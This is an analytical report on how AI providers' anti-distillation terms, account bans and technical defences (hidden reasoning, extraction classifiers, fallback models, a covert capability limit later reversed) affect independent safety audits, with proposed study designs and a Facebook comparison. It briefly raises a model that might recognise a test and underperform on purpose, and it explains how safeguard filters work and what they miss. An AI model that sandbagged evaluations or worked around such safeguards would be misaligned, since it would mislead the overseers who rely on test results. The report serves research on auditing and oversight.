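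In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, the clearest use of a ban on competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relied on WIRED's reporting, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry and improves safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

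Anthropic nevertheless promised to keep allowing OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies publicly accepted that testing a rival's model is legitimate, and disagreed only about whether OpenAI had done more than that. Anthropic did not have to prove its claim before restricting OpenAI's access. An academic could be cut off in the same way, and would have no communications department or competing model to fall back on.

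On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as @log4j for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to analyse the software in their own Samsung television, and lost about $500 of credit. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

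Other users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reported similar bans since 12 October. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental", according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*. These cases show that OpenAI can block research its rules allow, and may take more than a week to correct the error even after a public outcry. None of them concerned distillation or the testing of AI models.

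These individual cases are little evidence of how common the problem is. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI services, cites the same hub for 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3.3% of appeals succeeded, but that is not Anthropic's error rate, because over 96% of bans led to no appeal. The totals also do not separate researchers from spammers, so they cannot show how many auditors were banned. If one banned account in 10,000 belonged to an auditor, the total would include 145 auditors' accounts.

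### The anonymous accusation of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 an anonymous user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the post. The user said that Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model, and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said that the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated regression tests had caused the misunderstanding. Such tests send a product a fixed set of questions after each change to check that it still works.

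Auditors send similar traffic, so this case would be important if the user's explanation were right. But the user offered no evidence, did not publish Anthropic's message and did not return to the discussion. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The post received more than 450 votes, which suggests that many programmers found the worry plausible.

Several readers suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key. According to Anthropic's September report, there is a market in stolen access, and the keys most often come from legitimate customers who accidentally expose them in public code, apps or chatbots. The provider attributes a thief's requests to the customer who owns the key, so Anthropic could have been right that someone was distilling Claude through this account even if the company's denial was true. The company could check this explanation by comparing its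 own logs with the usage on its account.

A rumour from August has even less support. Daily News' *Discussion Sparked Over Alleged Anthropic Account Ban for Using Evaluation Harness* describes a tweet about Anthropic supposedly banning a customer for using its evaluation software with another company's model. The tweet's author was responding to someone else's complaint, and it is unclear which term the customer supposedly broke.

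### What researchers say about the terms

Longpre et al. gathered their evidence by talking informally among themselves and with colleagues who evaluate AI models. They grouped the observations into six themes but did not count how many people had each experience.

Some researchers waited until others had tested a model without trouble, then copied their methods. Some had reason to choose milder attacks, or to test text instead of more disturbing images. Others were unsure whether they could publish a flaw and told only close contacts about it, which could delay a warning to the public. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while outsiders might never receive a reply.

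The paper acknowledges that this sample is skewed, because it includes people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those deterred by the legal risk. That omission would make the problem look smaller. But the participants were arguing for a safe harbour, a promise that providers will not sue or suspend good-faith researchers, which could make them more likely to notice and remember bad experiences. They did, however, also report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

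For *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), which was supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They found some unease about legal retaliation, particularly among researchers whose work threatened developers' interests. They also thought enforcement rates seemed "quite low". The study does not estimate what share of researchers had lost access or changed a project.

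Their evidence of suspensions comes largely from Longpre and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. The claim that companies have threatened researchers over alleged distillation comes from Henderson and Lemley's legal analysis, and Henderson also co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues.

Members of the same group and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry body, argued in a letter to the US Copyright Office that the many signatures on an open letter supporting research protections showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect" (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The signatures show that people wanted these protections, but not that anyone abandoned a study for lack of them.

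The Copyright Office refused the researchers' request for an exemption. Shira Perlmutter, who led the Office, suggested at the time that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an Office official said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research. The Office therefore did not dismiss the researchers' complaints, but it also did not measure how much research the companies had prevented.

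More recent work has not filled the gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, 63 of whom had a PhD or were working towards one. It asked what had hindered their research with human participants and offered answers such as lack of money, time or collaborators. Provider terms were not among the options, since the survey had a different purpose. But it shows that researchers can reach this population, and a similar survey could include a question about provider terms with little extra effort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators working under contract may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions because of legal risk. It bases this warning on a 2023 paper and reports no new cases.

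Transparency scores are a poor substitute for such a survey. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment in which developers met an average of only 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. The figure is old, and it measures what companies disclose, so a company could improve its score by clearly publishing a rule against all outside testing.

### Audits that researchers had to change

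Researchers' descriptions of their methods provide more direct evidence that restrictions affect audits. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe trying to find out whether chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they flatter users at the expense of good advice. They created simulated patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and tried to test the chatbots through a web browser, as patients would use them. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing, and they published an account of these obstacles instead of a comparison of the chatbots.

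The terms were only part of the reason for this outcome. The team also could not find out which information about a user affected the answers, or reliably reset the chatbots between tests. The models changed without notice, and subtle differences in tone were difficult to judge. Permission to automate the browser would have solved none of these problems. Gorijavolu and colleagues report no suspension and do not say how many tests they dropped because of the terms, so their paper is good evidence of an obstacle but not of its size.

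Wang and colleagues give a clearer example. They capped their script's queries, partly to avoid bot detection, and this slowed their comparison of chatbot apps and APIs but did not prevent it.

Researchers can also switch to open models on their own computers, where no provider can cut off their access. VPNLab.io reports that people who investigate what their devices send to manufacturers have begun doing this. Switching lets them keep studying the same devices, but it doesn't help someone auditing ChatGPT, who needs access to ChatGPT itself.

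Providers have recognised that ordinary accounts are unsuitable for some tests. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants tried to make the models misbehave. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, the organisers had special APIs with high rate limits, designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts. This arrangement would have been largely unnecessary if the companies' normal enforcement reliably spared good-faith testers.

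### Testing the claim of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid useful research because they fear the consequences, even if nobody has punished them. The strongest evidence against a large effect is that much research appears to break the terms and is published anyway. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite more than a dozen papers on jailbreaks and other ways to bypass safeguards, and say that the terms of popular systems prohibit many such tests.

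Anti-distillation and output-use terms could still reduce independent auditing. Published papers come from researchers who went ahead, and a study that a university lawyer rejects early on usually leaves no public record. The number of published jailbreak papers therefore doesn't show how many projects were abandoned. The published work may also differ from what the researchers originally planned, with fewer prompts, a safer topic or a different model.

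Suspension probably poses the greatest risk to people who rely heavily on a provider. Longpre and colleagues note that it can interrupt all of a researcher's other work with the same models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes a similar argument about social media, where researchers who need a company's API may hesitate to publish findings from scraped data.

The expense of large audits and some researchers' lack of access can also look like a chilling effect. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released new models without giving the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the early access it wanted. Contract terms for ordinary customers do not explain that lack of early access. A survey would therefore need to separate fear of suspension from lack of money or access, and the effects of anti-distillation terms from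 those of bans on jailbreaking or automation.

Restrictions have made some audits slower, smaller or more expensive, and at least some researchers fear losing access. But no publicly documented case appears to show a provider closing an academic's or journalist's account because it mistook an audit for distillation. Such cases may be rare, or the people involved may have kept quiet.

### A study that could measure the effect

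The best design would record research projects before the provider's terms can influence them. A research funder could invite proposals for audits of commercial models and ask each applicant to register the questions, models, sample size and publication plan. Participating providers would then promise in writing not to suspend or sue the researchers on a randomly chosen half of the approved projects. All the projects would receive the same money and API credits. After 18 months, the funder would compare how many projects in each group were finished, how far they departed from their plans, and whether they were published. The register would show which projects were abandoned, and random assignment would make other differences between the groups unlikely to explain a large gap.

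Such a trial would need several hundred projects. If 60% of ordinary projects finish and protection raises this to 75%, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level gives the number needed in each group:

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

That makes about 300 projects in all. If protection raised completion only to 70%, the trial would need about 700. The funder could reduce the cost by studying intermediate outcomes, such as whether researchers cut their planned number of prompts, but it would have to choose these in advance.

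A trial could isolate the effect of anti-distillation terms only by permitting some projects to train models on outputs while keeping the other rules the same. Providers might refuse, especially if the resulting models could compete with theirs. The trial would also miss people who were too worried to apply, and researchers who knew they had not received protection might become more cautious than usual.

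A separate experiment with university lawyers and ethics boards could cover some of those missing people. Each would receive the same realistic study proposal with a randomly chosen set of terms, and decide whether to approve it, request changes or reject it. One set might ban training on outputs, another only automated collection, and a third neither. The experiment would show which clauses lead reviewers to request changes or reject the proposal, although they may decide differently about a real project. It would not require any provider's cooperation.

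A survey could then estimate how common these decisions are. Researchers should start from a broad list of people who might conduct audits, including journalists and academics who have never published one. They should ask each person whether they changed or abandoned the last project they considered, and the main reason. Asking about a specific project would give better evidence than asking whether the terms made them nervous. The researchers should also follow up with people who do not reply, since those with a grievance may be more eager to answer.

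Providers' records could show how often they suspend auditors, but a simple random sample of banned accounts would probably be too small to measure this. If an outside reviewer checked 1,000 of Anthropic's 1.45 million bans and found no auditors, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, or more than 4,000 accounts. The reviewer should examine extra accounts from groups likely to include auditors, such as holders of research credits, users with university or newsroom email addresses, and customers whom the provider suspected of distillation. The records would still cover only people who had started a test, so they could not replace the survey.

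## How technical defences against distillation affect test results

A provider can affect an audit without suspending the auditor, by hiding part of the model's output, blocking some requests, or passing some to a weaker model. The auditor may still collect thousands of answers and publish a score. The auditor can often correct for this interference if the provider marks the affected answers, but otherwise may not know it happened.

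| Defence | What a distiller loses | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Worked steps to train on | Evidence of how the model reached its answer |
| Withheld token probabilities | A detailed training signal for every word | A quick measure of how strongly the model favours an answer |
| Traffic classifiers | Answers to requests that look like harvesting | Answers to similar requests, and sometimes the account |
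| Identity checks | A cheap supply of new accounts | Anonymity, and sometimes equal treatment with older customers |
| Altered outputs | Text that is good to train on | Confidence that the answer is the model's usual one |

### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

OpenAI warns that extracting a model's hidden reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. Auditors often want the same information. If a model scores badly on a test of dangerous chemistry, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. The score could be identical in both cases, and the reasoning trace may be the only evidence that distinguishes them.

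OpenAI's API gives customers a summary of the reasoning, according to 新智元. Anthropic returns the full trace in encrypted form, with a readable summary on request. Summaries evidently leave out something useful, since Anthropic's student models scored 71.8% on a coding test after training on summaries and 80.4% after training on full traces. But an auditor may need different material from a student model. A remark such as "this looks like a test" teaches a student model nothing about coding, so the coding scores don't show whether summaries preserve such remarks.

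O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to reconstruct what an AI agent did. He accepts that a reasoning trace is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This seems right for auditors too. A trace is imperfect evidence because it can omit whatever determined an answer, but auditors have little to replace it with when a provider hides it.

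Auditors can instead ask the model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer, but filters against distillation can now block such requests. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists common wordings that lead to a block, including asking the model to fill in a scratchpad section before it answers or to complete a "reasoning" field in structured output. Benchmark prompts often ask for a scratchpad, and automated graders often use a reasoning field so that the grader explains a score before giving it. In the hypothetical university audit of names, the group could therefore get all its test answers from Claude but lose some of the grades because the filters blocked its grading prompts.

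Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. An auditor can usually switch to one of these, but the new wording may change the answers, which makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. A sensible check is to run the old and new wordings on a model that accepts both and measure the difference.

Other limits affect tests of whether reasoning makes a model more accurate or more biased. The simplest test sends the same prompts with reasoning on and off. According to Anthropic, customers can turn reasoning off in Claude Sonnet 5, but in Claude Opus 5 only at effort settings up to "high". At the two higher settings, the request returns an error. This restriction may have more to do with how the model works than with distillation, but it prevents anyone outside Anthropic from running the comparison at those two settings.

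Token probabilities are the numbers a model calculates before it chooses each word or word fragment. When developers withhold them, outsiders lose the richer training signal that developers can use to distil their own models.

It also makes some audits much larger. Suppose an auditor asks whether a tenant should pursue a lost deposit, and the model must answer yes or no. With the probabilities, a single request might show that the model favours "yes" by 62% to 38%. Without them, the auditor has to repeat the question and count the answers. The number of repeats needed for a margin of error of three percentage points is at most:

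1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

Sending the same question a thousand times also looks more like harvesting than sending it once. Reading the probability of a final "yes" directly avoids fewer runs with a reasoning model, because that probability depends on the reasoning before it. The reasoning varies from run to run, so the auditor would need many runs anyway.

### Outputs altered to resist copying

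Researchers have also tried to make the text itself worse for training. One method rewords the reasoning trace, which modestly lowered a student model's scores in the experiment described earlier. In another, the provider uses a small stand-in student model to estimate how much each candidate word would harm it in training, then makes the more harmful words more likely, within limits that keep the text readable. If the provider makes those words too likely, the answers get worse for everybody.

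Technical defences against distillation do not look very promising yet. Researchers compared nine of them, using a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student from the same family of open models. Paraphrasing the outputs barely weakened the student, and poisoning the data mainly made its conversation less fluent. Only removing the reasoning did much damage to its mathematics, lowering its score from 67.8% with no defence to 31.4%, but this did not affect its coding. The researchers assumed that the distiller would not try to get round the defences, so a determined laboratory would probably do better.

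A provider that alters outputs only for traffic resembling distillation could leave an auditor testing a worse product than the public uses. If it altered everyone's outputs in the same way, a black-box audit would still measure what the public receives. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to have announced that it degrades answers to suspected distillers, but Anthropic briefly degraded some answers for a related purpose without telling users.

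### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class available to the general public. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, Anthropic added filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The distillation filter was visible from the start because Anthropic's launch-day billing guide listed the codes developers would receive as "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction".

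A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the passage. The restriction covered requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the pipelines that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Anthropic might do this by altering the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or switching in a small set of retrained parameters.

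This hidden restriction and the distillation classifier both help enforce Anthropic's ban on building competing models. The classifier targets people who collect Claude's outputs as training data, while the restriction applied to people who used Claude for engineering work, even if they never trained anything on its answers.

The passage, on page 13 of a 319-page document, caused an uproar within hours. Some critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark Fable 5 or use it for public-interest research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. An evaluator who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. Lambert, who builds open models, said he could not trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter there too.

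Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The restriction targeted particular subjects, so its effect on an audit would depend on what the audit tested. At the average rate, it would affect six of the 20,000 requests that the hypothetical university audit sends to each provider, which is too few to matter. But a test of whether Fable 5 can speed up AI research would consist largely of the tasks that the system card listed, so Anthropic might have weakened most of the answers, and the evaluator would then have underestimated the ability that worried Anthropic.

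Anthropic gave two reasons for having the restriction at all. It feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It also argued that contract terms do little to restrain the people most willing to break them. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, replied that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it would apply equally to a visible restriction.

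Anthropic gave a more practical reason for secrecy, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly while wrongly flagging very few legitimate requests.

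This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a block learns at once which wording failed. But an honest user learns the same thing, and nobody can report a mistaken block they can't see. Anthropic chose visible filters for requests that might help someone build a biological weapon, where evasion would presumably matter more. The wish to release quickly probably explains the difference better than any special need for secrecy about AI development.

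Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that API customers would get a reason. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* accordingly lists a new code, "frontier_llm", and warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it.

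Making the filter visible led to more false positives, Anthropic told Goldman. One user soon got the fallback while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The user thought the work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. For an auditor, a visible filter that makes more mistakes is much better than a hidden one that makes fewer, because the auditor can count the visible mistakes.

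The filters that Anthropic disclosed from the start probably affected far more tests. Its early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but the share could have been close to that. A reporter for Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?" and got a normal answer to the same question a day later. Lambert said the public might not get Fable 5's published benchmark scores, because the filters would send some prompts to Opus 4.8.

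### Preserved thinking and the experiments it complicates

Anthropic introduced its next defence, preserved thinking, for new API accounts from 31 August 2026. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can build on it. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether anything before that reasoning has changed, including the system prompt, tools and earlier messages. If so, the request fails with an error, though developers can choose to have the API remove the reasoning and continue instead. Anthropic made the change because distillers commonly edit earlier parts of a conversation, but it acknowledges that other developers have good reasons to do so.

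The rule matters for experiments on conversations. Suppose an auditor wants to test whether an early remark about loneliness makes Claude more flattering ten messages later. The simplest design is to take a finished conversation, edit only the remark, and ask for the last reply again. With preserved thinking, the edited conversation either fails or runs without Claude's earlier reasoning, while the original still has it. If it runs, any difference between the two replies could come from the remark or from the missing reasoning. The rule doesn't affect audits that send single prompts, including the hypothetical audit of names, or tests in the Claude app, which handles the reasoning itself.

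The auditor can solve this by removing the reasoning from both versions. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests Claude without its earlier reasoning, which is not what users normally talk to. Alternatively, the auditor can rerun each conversation from the edited message onwards. This keeps the reasoning but costs more, and the conversations will also differ by chance, so the auditor needs more of them. Experiments that change the system prompt or the available tools halfway through have the same problem, although Anthropic now offers a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier messages.

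Replication also becomes harder. In four models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If one university published its conversations, another could read them but could not resume them with the reasoning intact, because the API would drop the reasoning without returning an error. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this restriction besides preventing distillation, since encrypted reasoning can contain private information that someone might share without realising.

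An auditor may also want to give the same unfinished conversation to several models and compare how they continue it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, this often loses the reasoning too. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning. The API's response lists the reasoning it dropped, so an auditor can find the affected answers afterwards.

In four models, among them Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the check on edited conversations applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. A script could therefore run normally for a laboratory with an older account but return errors for a doctoral student with a new one. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. But this means that an auditor who opens a new account to avoid special treatment faces a check that older accounts do not. In Fable 5.2 and the restricted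 Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account, which at least removes this inconsistency.

### What Anthropic reported in October

On 12 October Anthropic announced that, on early evidence, its defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. In the wording Reuters quotes, the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". According to 许, Anthropic credited three layers of defence. The first was preserved thinking and similar limits on access to reasoning. The second was a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third made repeated attempts expensive through tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after the attempts began.

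Anthropic put the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of its safeguard against biological weapons. That rate is negligible for most customers, but a large share of the blocked requests could still be legitimate. Suppose one request in every 1,000 is a distillation attempt, and the filter catches them all. Among a million requests, it would correctly block 1,000 and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, wrongly block 999, so about half the blocks would be mistakes. The real proportion depends on how common distillation is and how far below 0.1% the false-positive rate lies, and only Anthropic could work it out.

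Customers now pay for some requests that are blocked by mistake. In June a request that Anthropic blocked before Claude wrote anything was free and did not count towards the customer's rate limit. On 24 September Anthropic began charging for requests blocked by safeguards with false-positive rates below 0.1%. By November, according to the current *Refusals and fallback*, the charges covered biology, reasoning extraction and frontier model development, and all blocked requests counted towards the rate limit. Blocks for cybersecurity and general harms remained free. Anthropic charges only where it measures few false positives, so its false-positive rates for those two categories are probably higher. The 0.1% figure therefore may not apply to safety auditors, whose prompts are more likely to concern hacking or violence than Claude's reasoning.

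Charges for blocked prompts should rarely stop an audit. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 blocked prompts of 500 tokens each would cost $5. Tests of AI agents cost more because they often resend a long history with every step. At 200,000 tokens a request, and ignoring discounts for repeated text, 1,000 blocked requests would cost $2,000. The tighter limits on accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter are probably a bigger problem, since an audit that runs each prompt ten times will also repeat its false positives.

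### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI has adopted defences much like Anthropic's. Its API ties hidden reasoning to the messages that came before it, as O'Shei describes, but when a customer edits an earlier message, it automatically drops the reasoning that followed. Anthropic's API returns an error by default in that case, which is more annoying but better for research because nobody can overlook it. An auditor who reuses an edited conversation with OpenAI's models could unknowingly compare replies generated with the earlier reasoning to replies generated without it.

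OpenAI also scans the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, such as a search query or a command, for leaked reasoning. These instructions are often the best remaining evidence of what an agent is trying to do, so a mistaken block could remove the part of a test that an auditor most wants to see. 新智元 reports that when OpenAI detects one account in a linked network, it closes every account in that network. If a shared payment method or network address counts as a link, other research groups could lose access because of one group's false positive.

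OpenAI measured success differently from Anthropic, by counting how often six AI attackers extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts to its models. The attackers' success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, a relative drop of 99.6%. The two companies' results are not comparable, even though OpenAI's looks slightly better, because OpenAI tested attacks it had designed itself and Anthropic estimated what real distillers obtained. Neither result shows how the defences affect honest users, and OpenAI appears not to have published a false-positive rate.

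In June, Lambert suggested that a provider could not fully protect its reasoning without making the model less intelligent. The autumn figures count against a strong version of this view, since both companies report large reductions in their newest and most capable models. Eliminating the last few per cent could still make a model less intelligent. The best evidence would be benchmark scores for the same model with the defences on and off, which would also help auditors.

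Like the other two companies, Google hides its models' full reasoning, but it appears to have published nothing comparable on how often its filters stop distillers or honest testers. An auditor comparing the three companies' models therefore knows most about Claude's filters, which could make Claude look the most heavily filtered even if it isn't.

### When blocked requests bias an audit

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an audit that sends Claude 20,000 requests should expect:

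20,000 × 0.001 = 20 wrongful blocks

If the 20 missing answers are randomly distributed, they do not bias the failure rate. Even in the worst case, where all 20 would have been failures, the overall rate would change by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The filter's errors may well not be random, because it responds to the content and format of requests. The published error rate is also an average over all legitimate traffic, of which audits are a tiny part. If audits made up one request in 10,000 and the filter wrongly blocked 5% of them, they would add only 0.0005 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic's figure could therefore be accurate even if an auditor faced an error rate 50 times as high.

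Suppose another group sends a model 20,000 questions about medicines and counts the dangerous mistakes. Most of the questions are simple, but 1,000 ask for a difficult dose calculation, with the working written out first in a separate section. The filter classifies these 1,000 as attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them all. The model makes dangerous mistakes on 10% of the other 19,000 questions, but would have made them on 40% of the blocked ones.

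The group sees 1,900 mistakes in 19,000 answers and reports a failure rate of 10.0%. But the model would have made another 400 mistakes in the blocked calculations, so the true rate is:

(1,900 + 400) / 20,000 = 11.5%

The error is the share of requests blocked multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates, or 5% × 30 points = 1.5 points. This is more than three times the ordinary margin of error of about 0.4 points for 19,000 answers. Sending more questions of the same kind would shrink the margin but not the error, so the group would become more confident in the wrong figure.

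The blocks make the model look safer here because they fall on the hardest questions, whereas blocks on easy questions would make it look more dangerous. In an audit that compares names, the result also depends on whether the blocks fall equally on each name. If prompts with one name are blocked more often than otherwise identical prompts with another, the group has found a bias in the filter, which is worth reporting separately.

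### Correcting the result with logs

Auditors can correct for blocked requests only if they know which requests were blocked. Anthropic's API makes this fairly easy because it marks each refusal and usually gives a code for the policy area. If another model answers instead, the response includes that model's name. The code matters in safety tests because the model's own refusals carry the same general mark as those from a separate filter program. Without the code, an auditor could mistake the filter's refusals for caution by Claude.

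In the medicines audit, the log would contain 1,000 refusals marked as reasoning extraction. From that count, the group could calculate and publish the range of possible failure rates without assuming anything about the missing answers. The rate would be 9.5% (1,900 / 20,000) if the model would have answered every blocked question safely, and 14.5% (2,900 / 20,000) if it would have failed them all.

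A fallback model can do the blocked calculations, but its answers are not the original model's. Anthropic doesn't recommend a specific fallback for reasoning extraction, so suppose the group chooses one itself, and this model makes dangerous mistakes in 20% of the blocked calculations. The group could then defend four failure rates, each measuring something different.

| Question | Calculation | Failure rate |
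|---|---|---|
| How often did the original model fail when it answered? | 1,900 / 19,000 | 10.0% |
| How often would it fail if nothing were blocked? | 2,300 / 20,000 | 11.5% |
| How often does a user get a dangerous answer if blocked questions go unanswered? | 1,900 / 20,000 | 9.5% |
| How often does a user get one if the fallback model answers? | 2,100 / 20,000 | 10.5% |

A patient who uses the product may care most about one of the last two rates. A regulator who wants to know what the model can do without its filters needs the second. If the API did not name the fallback model, the group would report the last figure as though the original model had produced every answer. It also could not calculate the range from 9.5% to 14.5%, because it would not know that the fallback model had produced 1,000 of the answers. Fable 5's original restriction would have caused a worse version of this problem,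 since Anthropic marked none of the weakened answers.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system keeps a record of which model took over and can send the same organisation's later requests in that conversation straight to that model. If an auditor runs a prompt ten times in quick succession, one request could be blocked and the other nine could bypass the original model. Those nine answers carry no notice of a handover, because no model refused the requests, but the answering model's name and the usage record still show which model responded. It is simpler to switch fallback off during the main test and record the refusals.

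The best correction is to get real answers to some of the blocked questions. The group could resend the calculations and ask for a short explanation instead of full working. The new wording might affect accuracy, so the group should also reword a sample of the questions that were not blocked and see whether their failure rate changes.

If the provider exempts approved evaluators from the filter, the group can keep the original wording. It could run only a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 blocked calculations. If the model fails 80 of them, the group can estimate that it would have failed about 400 of the full 1,000, which recovers the true rate of 11.5%. The sample's margin of error is nearly seven points, but the blocked calculations make up only a twentieth of the audit, so this adds about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the final figure.

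## What happened when social media platforms restricted researchers

Social media companies have been cutting off outside researchers for longer than AI companies have, and some of those researchers have tried to count what they lost. Nobody has counted the audits that AI companies' terms prevent.

The platforms have usually cited privacy, and there is precedent for the concern. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data from Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook at the time also let apps read data about users' friends, so it later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. *Facebook Cares About Privacy* (2021) traces the company's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to this transfer. Facebook agreed to pay a record $5 billion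 under the 2019 settlement, according to the Associated Press reporter Marcy Gordon. After that, Facebook had good reason to be strict with other academics who collected its users' data.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University (NYU) wanted to see which political ads Facebook showed to whom. Volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the ads in their feeds and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one.

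Clark (2021) gave Facebook's account of the dispute in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. Facebook told the team in summer 2020, before the extension was released, that the extension would break its terms of service. In October it sent a formal letter giving the team 45 days to stop, a deadline that fell after the presidential election. The researchers continued, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, apps and pages and ended their access to its research tools.

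Clark, a product director at Facebook, complained that the extension evaded the company's detection systems. It also collected usernames, links to profiles and some non-public information, including data about people who had never installed it. The team had declined Facebook's offer of a dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than anything the extension could gather.

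Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", which implied that the order had required it to do so. The FTC rejected this within two days. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had already conceded this by then. Levine added that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

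Levine's letter refutes the claim that the law required the ban, but it does not settle whether the extension was safe, and Levine expressly declined to judge the dispute. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* provides better evidence on safety. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension twice and found that it collected ads and their targeting details, but no personal posts and nothing about the volunteers' friends. Mozilla was hardly neutral, since it had recommended the extension to its users and had lost a similar tool of its own to Facebook in 2019. But the code was public, so Facebook could have pointed to any errors in Mozilla's review. The Next Web's *Researcher banned from Facebook beseeches Congress to regulate social media* reports that the people who had not consented were all advertisers, whose ads Facebook itself treats as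 public.

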